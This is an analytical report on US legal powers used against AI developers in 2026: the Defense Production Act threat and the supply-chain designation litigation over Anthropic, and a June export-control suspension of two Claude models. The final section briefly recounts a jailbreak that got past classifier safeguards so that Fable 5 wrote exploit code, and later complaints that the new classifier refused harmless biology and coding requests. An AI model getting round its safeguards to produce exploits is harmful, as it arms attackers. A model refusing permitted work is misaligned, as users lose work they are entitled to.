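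The president also couldn't use IEEPA to charge the developer a percentage of its foreign revenue in return for permission to sell, because the Supreme Court has said the act does not allow him to raise money. But he can issue licences under the act and could probably attach security conditions to them. A developer that depends on foreign sales might accept conditions that he has no power to impose on its domestic business.

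### IEEPA on the five yardsticks

IEEPA covers many kinds of dealings, but only those with a foreign interest. A veto share covers fewer decisions, but it applies whether or not a foreign interest is involved. For example, its holder could veto a merger between two American companies, which the president could not block under IEEPA unless a foreigner had an interest in it.

The required finding is easy to make in practice, despite its demanding wording. Trump used a general emergency declaration from 2019 against TikTok 15 months later, and Beetlestone did not decide whether he needed a new one. To end an emergency against the president's wishes, Congress must pass a law over his veto, although Kavanaugh pointed out that it can also refuse to fund the president's actions.

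The president can act quickly when he doesn't need an agency to write the rules. In April 2025, Trump raised a tariff on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, and then to 125% the next day, whereas Commerce took 43 days to produce the TikTok list.

Judges can review whether an order goes beyond the act, but an unlawful order may stay in force for months before they stop it. TikTok won in court before its first ban took effect. The tariffs on nearly all trading partners, announced in April 2025, lasted until the Supreme Court ruled more than ten months later, even though lower courts had already found them unlawful. The government can also show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the company.

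The public usually learns of an IEEPA order, because the president publishes it and must report to Congress. TikTok's users knew about the bans early enough to sue. But the act doesn't require the president to report a threat to use it, so if a developer gives up a foreign deal after a phone call from the White House, there may be no public record.

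## The February 2026 threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday evening to let the armed forces use its model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. The penalties he threatened included an order under the Defense Production Act. Biden had used the Act to make AI developers answer questions, but Hegseth's order would have told Anthropic what to sell and on what terms. Anthropic refused, and no such order has come to light since the deadline passed, so no court has had to decide whether one would be lawful.

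### The contract dispute

In July 2025, Anthropic and three other American AI companies each signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department, according to Harris and Cho's Congressional Research Service brief, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. By February 2026, Claude was the only AI model in the department's classified systems. Staff used it for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. They had also used it, through the software company Palantir, in the American raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

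Anthropic's contract ruled out use for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Rozenshtein notes that the Pentagon originally agreed to these limits. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include standard "any lawful use" language within 180 days.

Anthropic's chief executive explained the limits publicly in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), which uses the administration's other name for the Defense Department. He objected to surveillance on principle, and argued that a promise to stay within the law would not prevent it. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mostly because he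 thought current models were too unreliable and would put soldiers and civilians at risk, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence.

Hegseth held that no company should dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions, or object to individual uses. That is a reasonable principle for a military customer, but it doesn't follow that the customer can force a supplier to accept it.

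### The ultimatum and what followed

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon would either cut ties with Anthropic and declare it a supply-chain risk, or invoke the DPA, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. Hegseth brought his deputy, two under secretaries and the department's top lawyer. A defence official had told Axios beforehand that the department was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now".

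Reports differed on what a DPA order would demand. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) described a threat to use the software without Anthropic's agreement. A senior official told Axios that the idea was to force the company to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. The first demand is about the terms of a sale, while the second might require Anthropic to build something new, which is much harder to justify legally.

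Amodei refused on 26 February. He offered to keep supplying Claude with the two limits in place, or to help the department move to another provider. The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation he had threatened but did not invoke the Defense Production Act.

The government does not appear to have used Title I to compel any AI developer since. Harris and Cho's summary of the actions against Anthropic, published in October, lists the halt to federal use, the designation and temporary export controls, but no DPA order. That same month, the Federal Trade Commission used its own subpoenas to seek documents on safety incidents from Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). A rated order that the developer didn't object to could have gone unnoticed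 in a purchase contract, but a developer would probably have publicised one it opposed.

### Priority access to the existing Claude

The Defense Department puts priority ratings on about 300,000 contracts a year, according to CSET. Rozenshtein considers its power to do so well established for software as well as hardware.

A simple priority order would have been useless to Hegseth. The Pentagon was not waiting for access to Claude, and the order would have delivered the same model under the same contract, including the two limits he wanted to remove.

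### Whether the president can impose a new contract

For anything more, the government would need section 101's power to make a company accept a contract. The clause granting that power, in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, begins "for the purpose of assuring such priority". On a narrow reading, it stops a supplier from refusing a priority order but gives the president no general power to dictate contract terms.

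James Baker, the former military appeals judge who wrote CSET's paper, found a similar ambiguity. The Act refers to performance "under" contracts, which suggests that a contract already exists, and then to "acceptance", which suggests a new one. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security read the Act broadly, so that a company must accept an order even for a product it doesn't normally make. Baker thinks Congress should have said so clearly if that was what it meant. The pandemic didn't settle the question, because companies such as General Motors and Ford produced ventilators by working with firms that already made medical devices.

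Commerce's regulation starts from the rule that a company must accept every rated order. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) then lists grounds for rejecting one, and three of them could matter to an AI developer:

- The buyer won't meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".
- The order is for an item the company doesn't supply, or a service it doesn't perform.
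- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years. This might cover an unrestricted model that a developer keeps for internal testing.

A company can use these grounds for rejecting an order only if it treats all its customers alike, and it loses them if Commerce directs otherwise. Hegseth's department could have placed a rated order on its own, but it would have needed Commerce or the president to override a rejection. An override only removes a ground for rejection that the regulation provides, and can't extend the Act to a demand that Congress didn't authorise.

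### Claude without the contractual limits

If the Pentagon had demanded the same model and asked only to remove the two restrictions from the contract, the government could have argued that it wanted the same product on different terms, because the weights and capabilities would not change. It could then have relied on the allocations power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate.

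Anthropic would answer that the limits are part of the service it sells and among its regularly established terms, and that it offers nobody a version without them. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, whom Rozenshtein quotes, considers neither argument "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favours the government.

Commerce's allocation rules make the government's case harder. The *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* in the Code of Federal Regulations lets Commerce issue an allocation order only when priority ratings can't secure enough of something for national defence, or when using them would severely disrupt the civilian economy for a long time. Commerce must first write a plan that describes the supply problem and estimates the effect on civilian customers, and the order must have start and end dates. The company must not impose terms that differ from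 those it used before the order, which seems to assume that its usual terms still apply. On that reading, an allocation order would have left the two limits in the contract.

There was also no shortage of Claude, because Anthropic was willing to supply as much as the Pentagon wanted for all but two purposes. Trump feared shortages when he invoked section 101 for medical supplies in March 2020 and meat in April 2020, as did Biden when he invoked it for infant formula in 2022. The meat order is the closest precedent, because plants had closed after workers caught the coronavirus and Trump wanted to keep the rest operating despite the safety concerns, but its aim was still to maintain the food supply.

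The government could have tried to get around Commerce's rules by having Trump sign an order himself. Baker notes that a president's own direction takes legal precedence over an agency's, and the Act doesn't mention shortages except where the government controls a material's general distribution in the civilian market. A court would then have had to decide what "upon such conditions" means with almost no precedent. The government might well have won that case, but it would have had much more trouble defending an order that Hegseth or Commerce issued under the existing rules.

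Baker points out that the Defense Production Act lacks the phrase Congress normally uses when it wants one law to override others. So even if the Pentagon had won, an order under the Act could have removed Anthropic's limit on surveillance, but the Pentagon would still have had to follow the surveillance statutes.

### Retraining Claude

Changing the contract might not have been enough, because Anthropic also trains safety restrictions into Claude, so the model can refuse requests that the contract permits. To remove those refusals, Anthropic would have to alter Claude's weights through further training, and Rozenshtein thinks the result would look much more like a new product.

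The government has two decent replies. The Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item, which could describe retraining. And Anthropic would struggle to deny that it performs this service, because Amodei said in his statement that it was the first frontier AI company to build custom models for national security customers. A defence consultant told Axios that the custom work might help Anthropic, since the Act speeds up the delivery of commercially available products and Claude's military version was specially built. That argument looks weak, because the Pentagon buys plenty of specially built equipment with rated orders.

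Anthropic's better argument is the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress. The doctrine wouldn't help against a simple priority order, because Congress plainly wrote the DPA to let presidents direct industry. It would help more against an order to redesign a product, because the government's reading would let a president make any capable company invent whatever he thought the country's defence needed.

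The closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. Apple, like Anthropic, faced a demand to create a tool that would defeat its own product's protections. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of the requests, saying that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". But the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps in courts' powers and has no provision for making companies produce things. The DPA expressly lets the government compel production, so the government would start from a stronger legal position against Anthropic. The comparison is useful for a demand to retrain the model, but has little bearing on a demand to change the contract, which would require no new software.

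Anthropic could also claim that retraining would violate the First Amendment. If decisions about how a model should respond are editorial choices, an order to reverse them would make the company express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, though several justices doubted how far that protection extends. The claim seems weakest for a separate military version of Claude, because users on classified networks would be unlikely to take its answers as Anthropic's own opinions. It would be stronger if the government demanded changes to the public version. It would probably fail against an order that changed only the contract.

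Compelling Anthropic would also be difficult in practice because the priorities power excludes employment contracts. The president could order the company to retrain Claude but couldn't use that power to stop its engineers from resigning. An unwilling team could also do the work slowly or badly, and the Pentagon would have trouble proving it.

### The price of refusing

Wilful refusal to obey a Title I order carries the same maximum penalties as refusing to report under section 705. Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) gives Anthropic's value as $380 billion, so its executives would worry more about the year in prison than the fine. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and if the company still refused, it would be in contempt.

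A company can ask Commerce for an exception by claiming that the order causes undue hardship or is contrary to the Act's intent. Commerce has 25 working days to answer, and the company must normally obey in the meantime. For a developer ordered to hand over an unrestricted model, an exception granted five weeks later would be of little use. Lawyers therefore expected Anthropic to go straight to court if an order came.

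The court would have had few precedents to follow. Baker found surprisingly little litigation under the Act outside the review of foreign takeovers, and most of the leading cases dated from the 1950s. He expected companies to invoke the Fifth Amendment's protection of property and even to argue that the allocations power had lapsed through disuse. He read the Act as not requiring companies to sell below fair market value, so the Pentagon would still have had to pay Anthropic at least that much.

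### Dangerous and indispensable

Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one implied that Anthropic was a security risk and the other that Claude was essential to national security. Rozenshtein also found them difficult to reconcile.

The government can explain only part of the contradiction. Hegseth presented the two measures as alternatives. He could also argue that the restrictions were themselves the risk, because a military that depends on Claude is vulnerable if the supplier can forbid a use, and that the DPA would remove them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made roughly this argument on CNBC in November. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that the department's suppliers include weapons developers, who can't rely on software whose terms forbid weapons development.

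This explanation justifies replacing Claude better than it justifies compelling Anthropic to supply it. If the Pentagon could safely do without Claude, an order was hard to call necessary, although the Act also allows orders that are "appropriate". If it needed Claude, excluding Anthropic was hard to defend as a way to protect the armed forces. CNBC reported that the Pentagon used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, which suggests that the official who said "we need them" was telling the truth. A court reviewing a DPA order might still have deferred to the president, but his lawyers would have had to explain why his defense secretary had been ready to ban the same product.

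### Baker's point about unused authority

Baker's remark that an available power can give enough leverage without being used comes from his 2021 paper, which used Covid vaccines as its example. The Biden administration prioritised contracts and talked to manufacturers, and got most of what it wanted without using the allocations power. Those companies were already keen to make vaccines and sell them to the government, though.

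Rozenshtein applied the idea to an unwilling company, arguing the day before Amodei's refusal that Hegseth didn't need to win in court and only needed a threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. The threat didn't change it. The $200 million contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size, the legal case against the company was doubtful, and the dispute was already public, so backing down would have been embarrassing.

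It is harder to tell whether the threat influenced anyone else. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before the meeting, and Elon Musk's company xAI had accepted them for classified work too. By 1 May, the Pentagon had agreements to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. These companies may have feared the DPA or the designation that Anthropic received. They may also have wanted the business and had no objection to the terms. Baker's idea is plausible but difficult to test with so little on record.

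### Criticism of the threat

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, both Democrats, criticized the threat the day after the meeting. Warren said Congress had not passed the DPA to give Trump and Hegseth "tools to extort American companies", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The senators also warned that using the Act this way would destroy the bipartisan support that keeps it strong. Losing that support could endanger the Act because Congress must keep renewing it.

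Some Republicans had called Biden's much milder reporting order "overreach", but few seem to have applied the same standard to Hegseth in public. Critics of government intervention have been more consistent. The National Taxpayers Union warned in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* that overusing the Act jeopardises its legitimate use in real crises. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) blamed administrations of both parties for turning a wartime law into a general-purpose tool. The strongest sign of bipartisan agreement in Congress is the unanimous committee vote for H.R. 7688, under which Trump would have had to tie a priority order on Anthropic to a declared emergency or disaster.

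### The threat on the five yardsticks

Title I would clearly have covered the timing of Anthropic's deliveries. It might have covered the terms of its contract, but probably not the design of its model. An ordinary veto share would have helped Hegseth even less, because he wanted Anthropic to do something and a veto can only block decisions. If the decisions subject to veto had included changes to usage policy, the government could have blocked new restrictions on Claude but could not have removed the two existing ones.

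Hegseth needed no finding to make the threat. An order would have had to meet only Title I's low threshold, although Commerce would also have had to write a plan first if it issued the order as an allocation order.

Hegseth's three-day deadline was shorter than the Defense Production Act procedure normally allows. If Anthropic had received a rated order at the meeting on 24 February, it would normally have had until 10 or 17 March to accept or reject it, depending on the rating. The Commerce Department's rules allow much shorter deadlines, down to six hours, but only for emergency preparedness orders.

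A judge could have reviewed an order under the Act within days, but Anthropic would have had difficulty suing over the threat alone, because the government had not yet required it to do anything and could say that it never would.

The public learned of the threat on the day Hegseth made it, but only because people who knew about the meeting talked to reporters. No law required the Pentagon to record it or to tell Congress. If Anthropic had agreed to the demand before the press heard about it, the only trace might have been a contract amended to remove two clauses.

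## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic from defence contracts

When Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms in February 2026, the Defense Department was free to end the contract and buy another model. But Trump and Hegseth also told every federal agency to stop using Claude, and tried to stop the department's contractors from doing any business with the company. By the end of September, one court had thrown out most of these measures and another had upheld the measure that matters most to defence contractors.

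### How refusing to buy becomes leverage

Like any customer that dislikes a supplier's terms, the Pentagon could have taken its business elsewhere, and the loss to Anthropic would have been minor. Anthropic's $200 million agreement ran for two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), so it was worth at most $100 million a year to a company valued at $380 billion.

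The pressure grows when the government's refusal affects what other people buy. In Anthropic's case it spread in four stages:

- The department planned to remove Claude from its own systems.
- Other agencies followed the president's instruction, including some with no military role, such as the Federal Housing Finance Agency.
- Contractors began looking for ways to stop relying on Claude. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.
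- More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what dealing with it might cost them, and investors raised similar worries.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the most the contract could pay in a year, and the company's total revenue must have been larger than that loss. Anthropic made the estimate for a lawsuit, so it had a reason to overestimate, but the government did not offer its own figure.

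The government may not need legal authority for the later stages. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California ruling, pointed out that the department has wide freedom to choose its contractors. It could therefore enforce even an unlawful ban by quietly denying new work to companies that ignored it, because a contractor that loses a bid can seldom prove why.

Lin distinguished the government's power as a customer from its power as a sovereign. Ending a contract is a customer's decision, and courts give officials more latitude when they manage their own contracts. She treated the measures against Anthropic as an use of sovereign power, because making a public example of one company works by changing how others behave. Several trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment without any "findings or process" beforehand.

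### From two social media posts to a removal order

Trump posted his instruction on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February. He told every agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", but gave departments that depended on it six months to phase it out. He threatened to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" against Anthropic, with civil and criminal consequences, if it was unhelpful during that period.

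A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the armed forces "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately. On its face, the ban would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to answer customer emails.

The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models the same day. State Department staff received a message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

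The Pentagon produced the formal documents afterwards. On 2 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo on the risk. Hegseth signed designations under two statutes the next day. On 5 March, the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, and to write the prohibition into current and future contracts.

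Michael was still trying to reach a deal after he described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security on 2 March. Two days later, he emailed the company about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

The older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a globalised technology industry had exposed military systems to attack. The department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two statutes share much of their wording, but the differences between them decided both cases.

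| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| With what effect | "deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" a system | "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation |
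| What the law protects | national security systems | covered information-technology products |
| Where a company can sue | federal district court | the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

"Subvert" suggests hostility, especially when an adversary does it. "Manipulate" can mean deceiving someone, or just handling something skilfully.

Under both laws, the secretary must find that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. These findings can't justify everything in the February posts. Section 3252 doesn't let the secretary exclude a company from other agencies or forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with it. The government later conceded that Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity had no basis in statute.

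Because the 2018 Act sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic had to file two lawsuits, which it did on 9 March. It had to win both to escape exclusion.

### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and gave her full judgment on 27 August. She found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition in section 3252, which she read as covering covert acts and hacks. Anthropic had stated openly which uses it would not allow. Michael had written that Anthropic was trying to "grant itself an operational veto", and that this brought it under the definition. Lin answered that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by insisting stubbornly on contract terms.

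The technical case for excluding Anthropic had also failed. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. Updating the model means replacing it with a new version, which the department tests first. In March Michael began warning of a doctored update instead. Lin noted that many software suppliers could attempt that, so Anthropic differed only in that officials said they no longer trusted it.

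The department had also skipped required steps. Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the files contained no discussion of any. His letters to congressional committees left out the explanation the statute requires. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Hegseth relied instead on Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

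Lin also ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for speech. Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The third point is usually hard to prove, but here officials had supplied the evidence. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the factors that raised the risk. The government argued that it would have acted in the same way if Anthropic had refused the terms without speaking publicly. Lin didn't believe this, because the department had worked with the two limits for about two years, had given the company a top-secret clearance and had never recorded a supply-chain concern.

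She also found that the government had breached due process by acting on its accusations before giving Anthropic a chance to answer them. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had required advance notice in the case of Hesai, a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

Anthropic relied on the *Youngstown* line of cases to argue that Trump had no power to issue a government-wide instruction at all. Lin held that it had not shown this, but she blocked the agencies from carrying out the instruction because it was retaliatory. A president might therefore be able to order a similar ban for non-retaliatory reasons. Her ruling also left the department free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and choose another supplier.

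### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government

The D.C. Circuit took a different view, and in April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

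On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Katsas took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", as *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. The paper is from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. Katsas wrote that the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." He accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive, but held that the 2018 Act doesn't require one.

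Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users wanted. In Lin's milder account of one such incident, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

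The majority rejected the rest of Anthropic's case as well, in reasoning that the National Law Review sets out:

- Less intrusive measures: Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow and uncertain review of every system that used Claude. The court doubted that the designation had hurt Anthropic more than an ordinary termination would have, as its reported valuation had since passed $900 billion.
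- Due process: the department needed to act quickly, so Anthropic could make its objections afterwards.
- Speech: Hegseth acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term. Officials had tolerated years of advocacy for AI safety without retaliating.

The majority found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's speech and its exclusion. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's memo, which Hegseth relied on for the other designation the same day. The memo listed the contract terms first, so a judge could reasonably conclude that the terms alone would have been enough, but the government didn't need a finding as strong as the majority's to win.

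Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She argued that a general phrase at the end of a list is normally read in light of the items before it, so "otherwise manipulate" should mean something like sabotage or malicious tampering. She thought Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor that can and will enforce a limit the department dislikes creates "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

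Henderson's reading seems better, though the text gives the majority some support. "Any person" is wider than "an adversary", and "extract data" appears in the list without the word "maliciously". But every AI developer decides through training what its model will refuse to do, so the majority's definition covers all of them. It can't help a secretary or a judge separate dangerous suppliers from safe ones, and it leaves the choice of whom to exclude almost entirely to the secretary's judgment.

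### The position at the end of 2026

Both rulings stand. In September the government argued that they concern "distinct agency actions" under different statutes, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Lin's permanent injunction blocks the section 3252 designation, but the section 4713 designation remains in force. Defence contractors must therefore keep treating the exclusion as binding, as the National Law Review advises, while civilian agencies can use Claude again.

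On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. They had not ruled by 16 November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its record. Such petitions usually fail, but *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, gives this one better odds than most because of the dissent, the conflict with the California case and the importance of the issue to the industry. If the petition fails, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

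The Supreme Court is more likely to hear a case when appeals courts disagree, and so far only one appeals court has ruled here. The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit decided. The National Law Review reported no further action in California after the permanent injunction.

### Other developers that set limits on use

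Suppose a second AI developer sells a model to the Pentagon through a software contractor and trains it to refuse help with mass surveillance. The Pentagon asks for a version without the refusal, and the developer declines. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the training counts as "manipulation" and the refusal interferes with something the department wants to do, so the secretary doesn't need to show that the developer is hostile, secretive or foreign. He must still find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work, but the court accepted a preference for a clean break as sufficient.

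Putting the limit only in the contract might be safer, since Katsas relied on what Anthropic had trained into the model, but perhaps not by much. He read "deny" as merely "to decline to grant or allow", which could describe a supplier that withdraws its service when a customer breaks the terms. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons were contractual for the Pentagon's version of Claude, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them or seeing how the department used the model.

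Lawyers have extended the logic well beyond AI. The National Law Review suggests that any online software provider could qualify because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer raises the case of a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection. These examples are a little alarmist, because a secretary who excluded every such supplier would have nobody left to buy from. The more likely danger is that officials will use the power selectively against a supplier they already dislike.

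The ruling also strengthens the threat of designation. In February, Anthropic's lawyers could tell its executives that a designation would be legally weak. A developer that receives the same threat now has to plan on losing in court, at least until a higher court rules otherwise. It can keep its usage limits and forgo the revenue if few government contractors build on its model, but if many do, it may give in before the department issues a designation.

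Contractors are likely to be cautious. The purchasing rules forbid using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract", and it isn't clear whether that includes a payroll tool that runs on Claude. Some contractors have received requests to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products. A company with shared staff and software may find it cheaper to remove Claude everywhere than to prove that its defence work doesn't use it.

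### The exclusion on the five yardsticks

The power to exclude a supplier covers its sales to the government and through contractors, but not its own decisions. Anthropic kept both of its limits, though this is weak evidence that a supplier can withstand the pressure, because Judge Lin's injunction protected the company from most of the measures after four weeks. The government cited Anthropic's growth in April and June as proof that the label did no harm, but Lin gave this little weight because the injunction was protecting the company by then. A veto share would not have removed the limits either.

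Both statutes formally require more than the Defense Production Act's priorities power does. The secretary must make a written finding of necessity, and section 3252 also requires him to tell Congress which milder measures he rejected. However, Hegseth announced the result before Michael produced the analysis, which came on the next business day.

Hegseth announced the designation about an hour after Trump's post and signed it four days later. The courts took much longer to rule on the merits. Lin granted a temporary block 17 days after Anthropic sued, but the merits rulings took 171 days in California and 200 in Washington. The department's 180-day period for removing Claude from its systems, counted from 5 March, ended on 1 September, more than three weeks before the ruling on section 4713.

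Judges could review both designations, and they disagreed, which shows how much the outcome depends on the statute the secretary picks. If Hegseth had relied on section 3252 alone, Anthropic would be free to sell to defence contractors today.

The president and the secretary announced the exclusion to millions of followers, but the government was less open about its reasons. According to its brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic received letters on 4 March but did not receive the determination Hegseth had signed on 3 March until 19 March (Anthropic, 2026). By then it had been in court for ten days. Section 3252 also lets the department limit what it discloses. An official who wanted less attention could skip the designation, decline to renew a contract and tell a few contractors why.

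## June 2026: one AI release stopped by order, another delayed by request

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest AI models without a licence, and within hours Anthropic had switched both off for everyone. Two weeks later, at the request of White House officials, OpenAI launched its newest model only to customers the government had cleared. In June, officials were deciding who outside the government could use a model, whereas the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February was about what the government could do with a model it was buying.

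### The jailbreak that Amazon found

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so the company offered it only to a small group of organisations for cyber defence. Fable 5 was the public version. One of its main safeguards was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous.

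Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government learned of their report within three days of the launch.

The two sides gave different accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. It says officials had given the company only verbal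 evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

Anthropic later found that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if the finding is right, attackers could already get the same help from models that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict.

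### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, "until further notice", and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Wilful violations of export-control law can bring up to 20 years in prison. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

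A "foreign person" here includes anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered a customer in London, an engineer in Ohio on a work visa, and some of Anthropic's researchers. Rozenshtein pointed out that locking out those researchers might remove some of the people Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Login checks would not have been enough, because many users reach Claude through another company's software. If an American firm builds Fable 5 into a sales tool, Anthropic receives requests from the firm and can't tell which of its employees typed them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned businesses to look for these hidden connections. The law firm called the order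 the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

### The terms on which access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce on 15 June, and they negotiated for most of the next two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks more requests that are harmless. After Fable 5 came back, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

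Lutnick relaxed the order in stages. In a letter of 26 June, he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and to its own foreign employees. He wrote that he could change the list "at any time" and reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public on 1 July.

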